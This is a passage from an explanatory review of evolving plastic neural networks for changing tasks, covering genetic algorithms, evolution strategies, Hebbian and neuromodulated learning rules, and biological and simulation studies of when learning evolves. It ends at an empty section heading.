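# Evolving neural networks that learn and adapt when their tasks change

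## What is being evolved when a network's task keeps changing?

Neuroevolution means designing artificial neural networks by simulated evolution. A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Each neuron multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce its output. Engineers usually find good weights by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjust all the weights to reduce it. Evolutionary search tries out many networks, keeps those that do well and makes altered copies of them, without calculating the effect of each weight on the error.

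If the task never changes, evolution searches for weights that do that task. A nonstationary task, one whose rewards, inputs or goal change over time, gives the search no single target. Evolution may settle on a network that does tolerably under every version of the task, produce one that identifies the current version during its lifetime, or keep producing specialists and replacing them whenever the task changes. Which of these happens depends largely on how fast the task changes compared with the length of a network's life.

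### Two ways to search

The terms come from biology. A genome is the list of numbers passed from parent to offspring, often just the network's weights. Fitness is the resulting network's score on its task. Mutation is a random change to a copied genome, and selection is the rule that genomes with higher fitness are copied more.

A genetic algorithm (GA) applies these ideas almost literally. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately bare one. Each generation consists of N genomes, each of them a long vector of weights θ. The algorithm scores them all and keeps the best T as parents. It then picks a parent at random, N − 1 times over, and gives each copy a mutation:

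θ′ = θ + σε

Here ε is a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the mutation. The last place in the new generation goes to an unaltered copy of the best genome, which is called elitism. Because scores in these tasks are noisy, Such and colleagues ran the ten leading networks through 30 extra episodes before choosing the best one. Many GAs also combine pieces of two parents (crossover), but this one did not. With populations of about 1,000, the GA evolved Atari-playing networks with more than four million weights. As far as the team knew, these were the largest networks a simple GA had produced at the time.

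An evolution strategy (ES) keeps no lasting population. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tested, there is one central set of weights θ. At step t the algorithm draws n random perturbations ε₁ … εₙ, runs a network with weights θₜ + σεᵢ for each, records its score Fᵢ, and moves the centre:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

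The constant α is the step size, and the sum runs over all n perturbations. The higher a perturbation scores, the further it moves the centre in its direction. On average, the step climbs the gradient of a blurred objective, which is the mean score over a Gaussian distribution of networks centred on θ. Such and colleagues therefore class ES with the gradient methods, but not their own GA.

The difference could matter when a task changes. A GA's population may still contain lower-scoring members that suit the new task, and selection can promote them immediately. An ES samples its networks around a single centre, so it must gradually move that centre to weights that work for the new task.

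### The outer loop and the inner loop

Both algorithms allow a network to change while it is being scored, so two processes of change can run at once. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, called them two levels of adaptation. The slow outer loop changes genomes across generations, while the fast inner loop changes a single network during its lifetime, the period in which it acts and earns its score. Offspring usually inherit the parent's genome but nothing the parent learned.

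The experimenter chooses whether the genome encodes the network's initial weights, its wiring, a rule for changing the weights, or some mixture of these. Such and colleagues evolved only the weights, which stayed fixed during play. Chalmers instead evolved only a learning rule, and every network began with random weights.

A network can adapt during its lifetime in two ways. One is synaptic plasticity, in which a rule changes the weights as the network gains experience. The other needs no change of weights. If a network is recurrent, meaning that some connections loop back, activity can persist, so a neuron switched on by one bad meal can stay on and influence later choices. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) describes a 2003 comparison on a foraging task in which recurrent networks with fixed weights did about as well as networks with changeable ones. In other robot experiments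 it reviews, fixed-weight networks could learn but performed worse. Coleman and Blair, in *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks for Online Learning*, rightly warn that an adaptive network need not be plastic. An experimenter who sees behaviour change within a lifetime must still examine the network to find out how it adapts.

Researchers call it meta-learning when the outer loop produces a system that can learn new tasks in the inner loop. The outer loop can be either evolution or gradient training.

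### A forager whose foods swap

Suppose a simulated forager meets 100 items in its life, in 50 pairs, each with one red item and one blue item in random order. One colour is nourishing, and eating it earns 3 points. The other is poisonous, and eating it loses 1 point. The colours swap roles from time to time without warning. Foraging tasks roughly like this, in which food and poison swap, are common in the field.

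Now compare three foragers. The first eats everything. The second has an inborn taste for red and never touches blue. The third is a learner that takes the first item it meets, sticks with that colour if it was good, and changes to the other colour whenever it tastes poison. Their average scores follow by arithmetic:

| When the foods swap | Eats everything | Born to eat red | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
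| A coin toss decides each item's value afresh | 100 | 50 | about 63 |
| Once, halfway through life | 100 | 50 | 147 |
| A coin toss at each birth, then no change | 100 | 150 or −50 | 149.5 |
| Once in thousands of generations | 100 | 150, then −50 after the swap | 149.5 |

In the first row, past meals carry no information about the next one, so the learner skips food for no good reason and the fixed compromise of eating everything wins. When there is a swap halfway through life, one taste of poison is worth acting on for long stretches, and lifetime learning is far ahead. In the third row, nothing changes during any forager's life, but the learner still wins on average because a genome cannot encode the result of a coin flip made at birth. *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* uses a model of development to make the related point that the ability to revise one's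 traits can evolve even in a constant environment, if the organism is uncertain which environment it is in.

In the last row, the inborn red-eater beats the learner by only half a point, the average amount the learner loses on its first taste. Any other disadvantage of learning widens the gap. After the swap, the red-eaters' score falls by 200 points, but selection compares only foragers alive at the same time, so this drop does not protect learners a thousand generations earlier. Mutants that prefer blue then take over. This is re-adaptation by mutation, and its speed depends on the population's evolvability, its ability to produce mutants that fit the new conditions.

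Theory and simulations in biology mostly agree with this ordering. *Plasticity and evolvability under environmental variability* (2022) cites a simulation of virtual cells that adapted through evolvability when change was rare and through plasticity when it was frequent. It also cites a model in which plasticity appeared under variable conditions and vanished completely in stable periods. *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* reports thresholds for one simulated population. When plasticity carried small fitness penalties, some form of it evolved consistently if R, a parameter that grows as the environment slows down, was below 100 and predictability was at least 0.3. Plasticity that organisms could reverse during life required faster change, with R at 10 or less. The thresholds are specific to that model, but the dependence on predictability as well as speed is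 general, and the forager's first row is an extreme case of it.

Real populations do not always evolve as theory predicts. In *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity*, populations evolved under slow, predictable temperature swings that lasted longer than a generation. In theory, they should have tracked these swings through mutation, but half of the replicate populations adapted to the hot extreme and the other half to a milder temperature. The paper suggests that the swings were too large for the time available. It also raises the possibility of bet-hedging, in which a population contains a spread of different types instead of one. *Is there plasticity in developmental instability?* describes a form of this in which a single mother produces varied offspring, so that some are likely to suit whatever conditions arise. A population of foragers could do the same by keeping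 both red-eaters and blue-eaters.

In an early example of re-adaptation, described in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano evolved a neural network on a physical robot, a wheeled Khepera 55 millimetres across. The robot earned fitness for moving fast without hitting walls, and its simulated battery ran flat in about 20 seconds unless it crossed a black patch of floor beside a small light tower. The genome encoded the network's 102 connection strengths and thresholds, which stayed fixed during a robot's life. A population of 100 took 240 generations, about ten days of continuous running, to produce a robot that headed for the patch when its charge was nearly gone. Floreano then moved the light to another corner and left the patch where it was. The previously best robot drove to the light and ran out of power there, but further evolution produced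 a robot as good as the original within 20 generations, even in the worst cases.

Twenty generations of that experiment take most of a day. Floreano thought much of the speed came from variety in the population, which had not yet converged on one solution. He expected later re-adaptations to become harder as that variety ran out.

### How a weight changes during a lifetime

Learning by synaptic plasticity needs a rule, and the field has a standard form for it. Coleman and Blair trace it to work by Niv and colleagues in 2002:

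Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

Δw is the change in the weight w of one connection at one moment, x is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal, and y is the activity of the neuron that receives it. The learning rate η scales the whole change. The coefficient A multiplies the product of the two activities, so when A is positive, the weight grows when both neurons are active together. This is the classic Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, and it is all that remains when B, C and D are zero. B adds a change that depends only on the sender's activity, C adds one that depends only on the receiver's, and D adds a constant change regardless of either neuron's activity. Evolution sets η and the four coefficients, and experience then sets w. The evolved values can be shared by the whole network or set separately for groups of neurons or single connections.

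If η = 0.1, A = 1 and the other coefficients are zero, the weight w from the forager's "red" neuron to its "eat" neuron rises by 0.1 when the forager eats a red item, because both neurons have activity 1. This happens even if the item was poison. With these settings, the rule strengthens whatever the forager has just done, so the network needs another source of information about taste. A common solution is neuromodulation, in which a further signal m multiplies the right-hand side of the rule. If m = −1 after poison, the same rule lowers the weight.

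Neighbouring fields use "plasticity" for different things. In neuroevolution it normally means synaptic plasticity, the change of weights just described. Biologists more often mean phenotypic plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. That includes learning, but also one-way developmental changes. *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms* gives the example of the armour that some zooplankton grow when predators threaten. A biologist could therefore call a recurrent network with fixed weights plastic when a neuroevolution researcher would not. In work on continual learning, where one network trains on a long series of tasks, "plasticity" means how well the trained network can still learn something new, which is more safely called "capacity to keep learning".

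### Where the idea came from

Around 1990 several researchers had the idea of searching for a learning rule. Chalmers's experiment is the easiest to follow. His networks had a single layer of connections and learned from examples with a teacher's signal. The change in each weight was a sum of ten terms: the input activity, the output activity, the teacher's signal, the current weight, and the six products of pairs of these. A 35-bit genome coded the ten coefficients and an overall scale. A genetic algorithm with 40 genomes ran for 1,000 generations and scored each rule by how well new networks had learned 20 simple classification tasks after ten passes through the examples.

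Over ten runs, the best rules averaged 92.3%, where chance was 50%. Two of the ten were versions of the delta rule, which engineers had devised by hand decades earlier. It changes each weight in proportion to its input and to the gap between the teacher's signal and the output. Chalmers put the rate of rediscovery at perhaps 20% of runs. He also conceded that he had chosen an encoding that could express the delta rule, which makes its rediscovery much less surprising. The more lasting finding came from varying the number of tasks. Rules that evolved on one task scored 89.7% on it but 53% on new ones, because they had the answer to that task built in. With about ten tasks, the rules performed almost as well on new tasks as on the old ones.

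In *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, a Montreal group around Yoshua and Samy Bengio proposed treating the learning rule as a function with adjustable parameters, tuned by gradient descent or a genetic algorithm. Many neurons would share the function, which could use only local information. The group tested the approach on problems including conditioning and Boolean functions, and Soltoggio and colleagues count the work among the first to put a modulatory term in the rule. *On the Optimization of a Synaptic Learning Rule* (Bengio, Bengio and colleagues, 1997) added a theoretical analysis of how such rules generalise.

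In *Evolution of Plastic Neurocontrollers for Situated Agents*, Floreano and Mondada (1996) again evolved controllers on a real robot, but this time the genome specified how each connection should change, using one of four variants of the Hebbian rule. Floreano reported that the resulting networks could organise the robot's behaviour in a few seconds. He added that the environments in those first tests had been static, so the experiments had not yet shown that evolved learning could cope with a change.

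Soltoggio and colleagues surveyed about two decades of experiments in the field, which they called evolved plastic artificial neural networks. They saw repeated signs that plasticity helped evolution, sometimes even on tasks that required no learning. But they judged the early robot work a proof of concept, since recurrent networks with fixed weights had often learned just as well.

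## When does selection favour learning over fixed behaviour?

Learning gives no advantage, as the forager's scores showed, when foods almost never change or when past meals don't help predict the next one. *On the Evolution of Learning* describes a 1991 proposal by the biologist David Stephens that learning is advantageous between these extremes, where conditions change from one generation to the next but stay regular within a generation.

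Change alone is therefore not enough for selection to favour learning. Suppose that one of two actions is better in 80% of generations. An animal born to take that action is right 80% of the time. If early experience points to the better action only 70% of the time, an animal that follows its experience does worse, even though the world changes. If experience is right 90% of the time, the learner does better. In this simple case, selection favours learning when following experience is right more often than always taking the inborn action.

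Biologists had few hard facts about how learning evolves, as Dunlap and Stephens (2009) remarked in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, a doctoral thesis that Stephens supervised, supplied some by breeding fruit flies under controlled patterns of change. The first experiment varied how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was over 30 generations, and the combination determined whether the flies evolved to learn. A second experiment varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and reliable colours had the opposite effect. Selection can therefore adjust what an animal learns about, as well as whether it learns. Biologists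 call this prepared learning, and Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, modelled its value and tested the model by experimental evolution.

The same holds for simulated organisms. In the digital evolution experiments of *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, reflexes evolved when patterns stayed stable across generations. Learning evolved when patterns varied across generations but held steady for periods within a lifetime. It also needed some patterns that were stable across generations, because it was built from the reflexes they had produced.

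Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, but they warn that "change" means very different things in different models. Neural network simulations also differ in this way, since some change the task only between lifetimes and others change it during a lifetime. The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about what looks like the same question.

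### The price of finding out

Even when reliable experience is available, an animal may do better to ignore it, because gathering experience takes time the animal could spend eating. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, modelled this trade-off explicitly with a very small task, the two-armed bandit. An agent repeatedly chooses which of two levers, or arms, to pull.

One arm always pays 0. The other is risky and pays a random amount r. Its mean payment, μ, stays constant during a lifetime of T pulls and is redrawn for each new lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. Individual payments vary around μ with standard deviation σl. σp measures how much lifetimes differ from each other, and σl measures how noisy the payments are within a lifetime. Because the risky arm pays less than 0 on average, an agent that knows nothing should avoid it.

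The strategy that Lange and Sprekeler analysed is to pull the risky arm n times, estimate its mean, and then use whichever arm looks better for the rest of life. The best number of exploratory pulls is

n* = the n that maximises −n + E[(T − n) · μ · p(μ̂ > 0)]

E is the average over all possible lives. The first term, −n, is the expected cost of exploring, since each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The second is what the agent earns in its remaining T − n pulls. It earns μ per pull if it goes on with the risky arm, which happens only if its estimate μ̂ is above zero, and otherwise it earns nothing. The estimate blends what the agent should expect from birth with what it has seen:

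μ̂ = (−1/σp² + n·r̄/σl²) / (1/σp² + n/σl²)

Here r̄ is the average reward over the n exploratory pulls. With few or noisy pulls, μ̂ stays close to −1, and it moves towards r̄ as the evidence increases.

Take a lifetime of 100 pulls and σp = 0.5. The risky arm is then the better one in only about 2.3% of lives, and usually by a small margin. Suppose, generously, that a single pull revealed μ exactly. The agent would keep the risky arm when μ was positive and collect 0 otherwise, so its average earnings per pull would be the average of whichever is larger, μ or 0. For a normal distribution with mean −1 this is

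v = σp·φ(1/σp) − Φ(−1/σp)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For σp = 0.5, v is about 0.004. The 99 remaining pulls are worth about 0.42 in total, and the exploratory pull costs 1. It never pays. The agent would need a life of about 237 pulls just to break even.

Doubling the spread of μ to σp = 1 makes the risky arm better in about 16% of lives and raises v to about 0.083, almost 20 times its previous value. Knowing μ perfectly is then worth about 8.2 over the remaining 99 pulls, so exploring can be worthwhile.

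These values are upper bounds, because one real pull does not reveal μ. Noise shrinks the range over which the agent's estimates vary from life to life. To allow for it, replace σp in the formula for v with s, where s² = σp⁴/(σp² + σl²/n). The resulting best strategies are:

| Spread between lives, σp | Noise, σl | Lifetime, T | Best number of exploratory pulls | Net gain over never exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
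| 0.5 | any | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 500 | about 12 | 4.0 |

The fourth row is the interesting one. The risky arm is still the better arm in 16% of lives, and an agent that somehow knew this would profit from switching. But finding out takes so many pulls that too little life remains in which to use the answer, and the agent should stick with the safe arm from birth. At this noise level exploring starts to pay only when a life lasts about 370 pulls. (An agent free to break off after some terrible early pulls would do a little better than these numbers, which fix n in advance.)

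The familiar reason to hard-code a behaviour is that it is nearly always right. Lange and Sprekeler add that a hard-coded behaviour may often be wrong and still be the best available, because the right behaviour takes too long to learn.

### A boundary with two kinds of network beside it

Lange and Sprekeler calculated n* for many combinations of σp and σl and found a sharp boundary between a region where the agent should explore and one where it should not. Longer lifetimes enlarged the region where learning is worthwhile.

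Lange and Sprekeler then tested whether trained networks would show the same boundary. They used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with built-in memory cells. Each had 48 hidden units and received its previous action, its previous reward and the current time. Gradient descent set the weights over 30,000 training lifetimes. The weights then stayed fixed while a network played, so any learning within a life had to occur in the network's persisting activity. To count exploratory pulls, they tested the networks on bandits whose risky arm always had a mean of −1, which made it the worse arm. The trained networks reproduced the calculated pattern, including its shift with lifetime. In the learning region, a network's internal activity settled into one of two states, depending on which arm was better. In the other region, it settled into a single state, and the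 network chose the safe arm even in lives where the risky one was better.

Near the boundary, identical training could produce very different strategies. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting conditions, with T = 100 and task settings just inside the region where learning is optimal. Some networks never pulled the risky arm, while the rest explored by widely varying amounts. With settings further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks developed much the same strategy.

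The last row of the table shows how such a split can arise. Twelve exploratory pulls give up 12 units of reward and return about 16, a net gain of about 4. Three pulls give up 3 and return only about 2.1, a net loss of about 0.9. Exploring a little is therefore worse than not exploring, so the reward has two peaks with a dip between them. A network that begins without exploring and changes in small steps must get worse before it can reach the higher peak, which is a small example of what researchers call deceptive search.

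These networks did not evolve, so a mutating population could divide differently between the two sides of the dip. The share of networks that ends on each side depends on the search method, but the boundary is a property of the task and holds for any method.

Lifetime also affected behaviour in a richer task. Lange and Sprekeler trained larger LSTMs to walk around a 6 × 6 grid containing three rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11, and each stayed in place for one lifetime. Reaching a reward sent the agent back to its starting corner, so it could collect the same reward repeatedly. Agents trained on short lives kept going straight to the small, certain reward. With longer lives they searched for the medium reward, and with longer ones still for the largest. When too little time remained to reach a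 distant reward, they went back to the near one. But the strategies were tied to the lifetime used in training, and the further the test lifetime was from it, shorter or longer, the more performance fell.

### How fast should a learner learn?

A bandit player can stop learning once it has chosen an arm, because nothing changes before the end of its life. If the environment can switch at any moment, a learner has to remain able to change its weights, and how fast they change is also subject to selection. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, studied this with evolved synaptic plasticity. They started partly from the premise that natural environments change during an organism's life in ways it cannot anticipate, citing Ellefsen (2014), *The Evolution of Learning Under Environmental Variability*,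 among others.

The simpler agent does not move. It receives a series of foods, each a random mixture of ingredients, and must predict how nourishing each one is. Every ingredient has a value between −1 (poison) and 1 (nourishment), and a food's value is the sum of its ingredient values weighted by their amounts. The network is a single output neuron with one connection from each ingredient sensor, so a perfect network would have weights equal to the ingredient values. After each prediction y, the agent receives R, the food's true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ.

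There are two environments, E₁ and E₂, and at each time step there is a probability p of switching between them. The distance d sets how different they are:

E₂ = (1 − 2d)E₁

The two environments are identical at d = 0, and at d = 1 all foods and poisons swap roles. Each agent starts life with weights halfway between the two environments, which is the best fixed compromise. At d = 1 those weights are all zero, so a newborn agent treats all ingredients alike.

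The rule that changes the weights extends the Hebbian form with a second set of terms that the reward multiplies:

Δw = η[R(θ₁xy + θ₂y + θ₃x + θ₄) + (θ₅xy + θ₆y + θ₇x + θ₈)]

A genetic algorithm evolved the learning rate η and the eight coefficients. It copied the best 10% of each generation unchanged and filled the other places with their mutated offspring. After every update the program also subtracted the mean from the weights, which helped a little because the values of the ingredients also average zero.

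The evolved learning rate, η, was higher when the two environments differed more and lower when there was more noise. When the environments were fairly similar and the noise was strong, η fell to about zero, and the agents kept their inborn compromise between the two environments for life. Learning from misleading feedback would have harmed them more than ignoring the switches between environments did.

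The third was the rate of change. Giannakakis and colleagues measured its effect with d = 1 and σ = 0.25. As p increased from zero, the evolved learning rate climbed quickly to a peak, then declined slowly to zero. When switches are rare, an agent has time to settle and gains from slow, steady learning. More frequent switches make each stay shorter, so the agent has to learn faster to benefit from what it learns. When switches come faster still, the agent is always correcting for an environment that has just gone, so it does best to stay near the middle.

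Learning faster after a switch also makes the learned weight more sensitive to noise. In a simple case, one ingredient is always present in the amount 1, and a rule moves its weight a fraction η of the way towards each observed value. With η = 0.1, the weight takes about seven meals to close half the gap after a switch. Once settled, it varies around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.23σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each observation. With η = 0.5, it closes half the gap in one meal, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.58σ. Fast learning is therefore more useful when the environments differ a lot and the feedback has little noise.

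### Two tasks, two rules

In the prediction task, evolution arrived at nearly the same rule across 100 combinations of distance and noise. The coefficient θ₃ went to 1, θ₅ went to −1 and the others went to about 0, which leaves

Δw = ηx(R − y)

This error-correcting rule is the delta rule, which Chalmers's genetic algorithm had found in some of its runs, with the reward replacing the teacher's signal. When the predictions are right on average, the average weight change is zero, so the weights settle at the true ingredient values.

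Giannakakis and colleagues then made what looks like a small change. The output became a decision, 1 for eating the food and 0 for refusing it, and fitness became the total value of the food eaten. The learning rate still responded to the environment in the same way. The rule did not stay the same:

if the agent refuses (y = 0): Δw = ηx[θ₃R + θ₇]

if the agent eats (y = 1): Δw = ηx[(θ₁ + θ₃)R + (θ₅ + θ₇)]

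In each case the weights go up or down depending on whether the reward is above or below a threshold set by the agent's decision. The agent no longer has to estimate a food's exact value, only its sign. A rule that seems to be the natural solution to foraging may therefore suit only one way of scoring the task.

In this set-up, the agent learns the value of a food even after refusing it. Unlike in the bandit, it loses no reward by exploring, so noise is the main thing that can make learning a disadvantage. An agent that learned only from what it ate would also risk losing reward while exploring, as in the bandit.

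### When the learner has to move

Giannakakis and colleagues also placed the plastic network inside a moving agent. Each agent lived for 5,000 time steps in a two-dimensional world scattered with food, and its fitness was the total value of the food it ate. The plastic network evaluated the nearest food and passed the result to a motor network with hidden layers of 30 and 15 neurons, which also received the food's distance and direction and the agent's speed and energy. The motor network's weights evolved alongside the learning rule but stayed fixed during the agent's life. After about 100 generations, agents could steer reliably towards good food and away from bad.

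The moving agents' evolved learning rate again rose with the distance between environments, although this was a simpler test in which agents started at the halfway weights and the environment never switched. When the environment did switch, the learning rate fell as switches became more frequent, without the initial rise seen in the stationary agents. Giannakakis and colleagues suggest that the moving agents had too little data and perhaps too short a life. The experiments with moving agents also used lower switching probabilities, which makes a direct comparison difficult, and the researchers do not regard the result as conclusive.

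The rules themselves changed much more. The stationary agents had evolved one tidy rule, while the best moving agents had rules with almost no visible pattern. Some had weights opposite to the true values of the ingredients, so good food got a negative signal. These agents did just as well as the others because their motor networks had evolved to approach whatever got a negative signal, which worked as long as the signal stayed consistent.

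To test this explanation, Giannakakis and colleagues reduced the plastic network's output to a 0 or a 1. This left less for the motor network to decode, so the plastic network had to do more of the sorting. Performance did not drop, the evolved rules became more orderly, and the learned weights followed the true values more closely. An untidy rule in an evolved network may therefore still work well, because the fixed part of the network may have evolved to decode the plastic part's output.

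### When the change comes between generations

Much of the biological argument concerns slower change, where each individual lives in one stable environment but its descendants may live in a different one. *Learning and evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes learning as a supplement to re-adaptation by mutation, for changes too fast for evolution to track.

*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) examines when mutation alone is no longer enough to keep up with a changing environment. The study simulated the evolution of populations of 1,000 individuals, each with a 10-node network that predicted a food's energy from a single cue, such as its colour. The cues lay on a circle, and energy was highest at one point and fell away on either side. This peak moved a small, medium or large distance every 1, 10 or 100 generations.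 Each individual lived for 500 time steps. It could spend the first part of its life sampling foods and adjusting four of its network's connections with the delta rule. For the rest of its life, it ate the food with the highest predicted energy out of five at each step, so a longer learning period left less time to eat.

How well populations did without learning depended heavily on how the environment changed. When the peak made a small move every 100 generations, populations that could not learn chose food practically as well as those that could, and they gained more energy because they had more time to eat. When the peak made a large move every generation, populations that could not learn did no better than random choice, which achieved about 41% of the best available energy. Kozielska and Weissing then let the length of the learning period evolve too. It often shrank towards zero where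 change was rare and small, but settled at around 17 samples where the environment changed every generation.

Shorter lives worked against learning, as expected from the bandit analysis. When life lasted only 50 steps, each sample took 2% of a lifetime, and learning survived under fewer patterns of change. Where it survived, individuals took fewer samples but spent a larger share of their lives on them.

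Making wrong choices more harmful did not guarantee learning either. When Kozielska and Weissing narrowed the energy peak so that only a few foods were worth eating, learning evolved less easily, even though it should have been more valuable. Most of the foods an individual sampled now had almost no energy, and finding one worthless food gives little idea of where the good ones are. Learning therefore needs informative experiences as well as accurate feedback.

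Once learning had evolved, the learning rate was close to 0.5 almost regardless of how often or how much the environment changed, and the number of samples barely depended on either. This goes against the expectation that differences in how fast and for how long animals remember can reflect tuning to their ecological conditions. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) describes that expectation as well recognised. The result also seems to contradict Giannakakis and colleagues, who found that learning rates depended strongly on both the size and the speed of change.

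Kozielska and Weissing suggest that their networks had more freedom than earlier models because learning changed four weights at once, and with them a whole curve of predictions. The timing of environmental change is probably at least as important. In their simulations, the environment never changed within a lifetime and the feedback contained no noise. Every learner therefore had to find the peak only once, early in life, however often it had moved in the past. In the other experiment, the target kept moving during life and the feedback was noisy, so fast learning had a drawback. If this is right, the two results are consistent, with the rate of change between generations mainly determining whether learning is worthwhile and the rate of change within a lifetime determining how fast it should be.

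In simulations that began with random networks, the learning period could shrink to zero before the networks were good enough to benefit from it. Kozielska and Weissing therefore fixed the period at 20 samples for the first 10,000 generations and only then let it evolve. Their results mostly show when selection maintains learning that already exists, which is easier than evolving it from scratch, although in some runs learning disappeared and later evolved again.

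### What happens to the inborn part

Learning also changes which genomes selection favours. Nolfi and Parisi (1996), in *Learning to Adapt to Changing Environments in Evolving Neural Networks*, evolved controllers for a small Khepera robot that had to find a target it could not sense, in a 60 by 20 centimetre arena with either dark or light walls. The robot needed to cover a lot of ground without hitting the walls, but their colour affected its sensor readings. Robots that could not learn evolved a compromise that worked tolerably with both colours. In the learning robots, one part of the network produced a teaching signal for the rest, and these robots could identify which kind of arena they were in and adjust how they explored. Researchers who later tested this self-teaching design found clear defects in how it generalised, so the study is better evidence that learning can replace a compromise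 with behaviour suited to each environment than that this design is a good way to achieve it.

Populations with fixed behaviour can also split into specialists rather than evolve a compromise. Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, simulated foragers with two kinds of food whose supply changed with the seasons. Each forager inherited an aptitude between 0 and 1, and the better it was at finding one food, the worse it was at finding the other. The population without learning split into two groups of similar size, each specialising in one food and enduring the seasons when that food was scarce. The learners evolved aptitudes near the middle, from which they could move towards whichever food was in season.

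Their mathematical model shows why. Without learning, a forager's success with the two foods is a^q and (1 − a)^q, where a is its inborn aptitude for the first food and q sets how badly half-developed skill performs. With q = 2 and equal amounts of both foods, a specialist averages 0.5 and a generalist with a = 0.5 averages only 0.25. If each forager can shift its skill by up to δ = 0.5 in either direction during life, the generalist can become perfect at both foods and scores 1, minus a penalty for learning. A specialist with the same ability to learn can get only halfway to the other skill and scores 0.625 minus the same penalty, so the best inborn aptitude moves from the extremes to the middle.

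That depends on the forager learning fast enough for the length of a season. If it has time to shift its skill by only 0.3, the best aptitude in this example is 0.7 or 0.3, which is partway back towards specialising. If it has no time to shift at all, specialists do best again.

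## What learning rules evolve, and how do they work?

A forager that switches foods with the seasons needs a learning rule that can build a preference and later undo it. Undoing a preference is harder than building one, and a network with only two weights is enough to show why.

### A reversal with two weights

For example, a simulated animal might repeatedly walk up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turn left or right at the top. One arm contains food, which gives a reward of 1, and the other is empty, which gives 0. The animal's network has a weight of 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. The animal chooses the arm with the larger weight, and after each trial only the chosen arm's weight changes.

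Under a plain Hebbian rule, the weight for the chosen turn grows on every trial, whether or not the animal finds food. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight for turning left goes from 0.6 to 1.1, then to 1.6, so the animal turns left for the rest of its life, even if the food was always on the right.

Now let the chosen weight change by

Δw = 0.5 × (reward − 0.5)

A rewarded trial adds 0.25 and an unrewarded one subtracts 0.25. If the left arm is empty, one trial lowers left to 0.35, which is below 0.4, so the animal tries the right arm next.

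This works less well after a long run of success, because the animal takes longer to switch. Suppose it finds food on the left ten times before the food moves. By then left has climbed to 3.1 and has to fall below 0.4 in steps of 0.25, so the animal walks into an empty arm 11 times before it switches. In general, k rewarded trials take k + 1 unrewarded trials to undo.

A cap on the weights solves most of this problem. If no weight can exceed 1, the weight for left reaches the cap on the second rewarded trial, and the remaining eight add nothing. After the food moves, the weight falls to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the switch takes 3 trials. The error-correcting rule that evolved in Giannakakis and colleagues' prediction task needs no separate cap. If the change is 0.5 × (reward − w), the weight levels off near 1, and the switch takes 2 trials.

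The drawback of a cap is that the animal can't store much evidence. Suppose the left arm is still the better one but has food only 80% of the time. Any three trips there in a row have a 0.8% chance of all going unrewarded, after which the capped animal abandons the better arm. An animal with a left weight of 3.1 would keep choosing left. The best cap therefore depends on how often the food moves and how noisy the rewards are, as the best learning rate does.

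### A signal that can change sign

The term (reward − 0.5) is the neuromodulatory signal in this example. To undo a preference, this signal must be able to go negative as well as depend on reward. If the change were 0.5 × reward, an empty trip would change nothing, left would stay at 0.6, and the animal would be as stuck as under the plain rule.

Niv, Joel and colleagues, in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002), evolved a rule of this general kind for simulated bees. The flowers could change in value while the bees foraged. According to *Learning with Delayed Synaptic Plasticity* (Yaman, Iacca and colleagues, 2019), the bees learned from reward, and evolution set the parameters of a Hebbian rule that combined the activities of the two neurons in a complex way.

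In *Evolutionary advantages of neuromodulated plasticity in dynamic, reward-based scenarios* (2008), Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues also evolved the source of the signal in T-maze learners. Their networks could contain a second kind of neuron, whose output regulated the plasticity of other neurons' connections. The reward moved during an agent's life, so the agent faced the same problem as the animal in the two-weight maze. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, credit this line of work with solving changing tasks that had been intractable for fixed-weight networks and for plastic networks without modulation.

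"Intractable" is probably too strong, because recurrent networks with fixed weights did well in the 2003 foraging comparison that *Born to Learn* describes. But Lin and Chen also suggest that plasticity gave so little advantage there because the rules depended only on the activity of the two connected neurons and had no reward term.

### Learning only from mistakes

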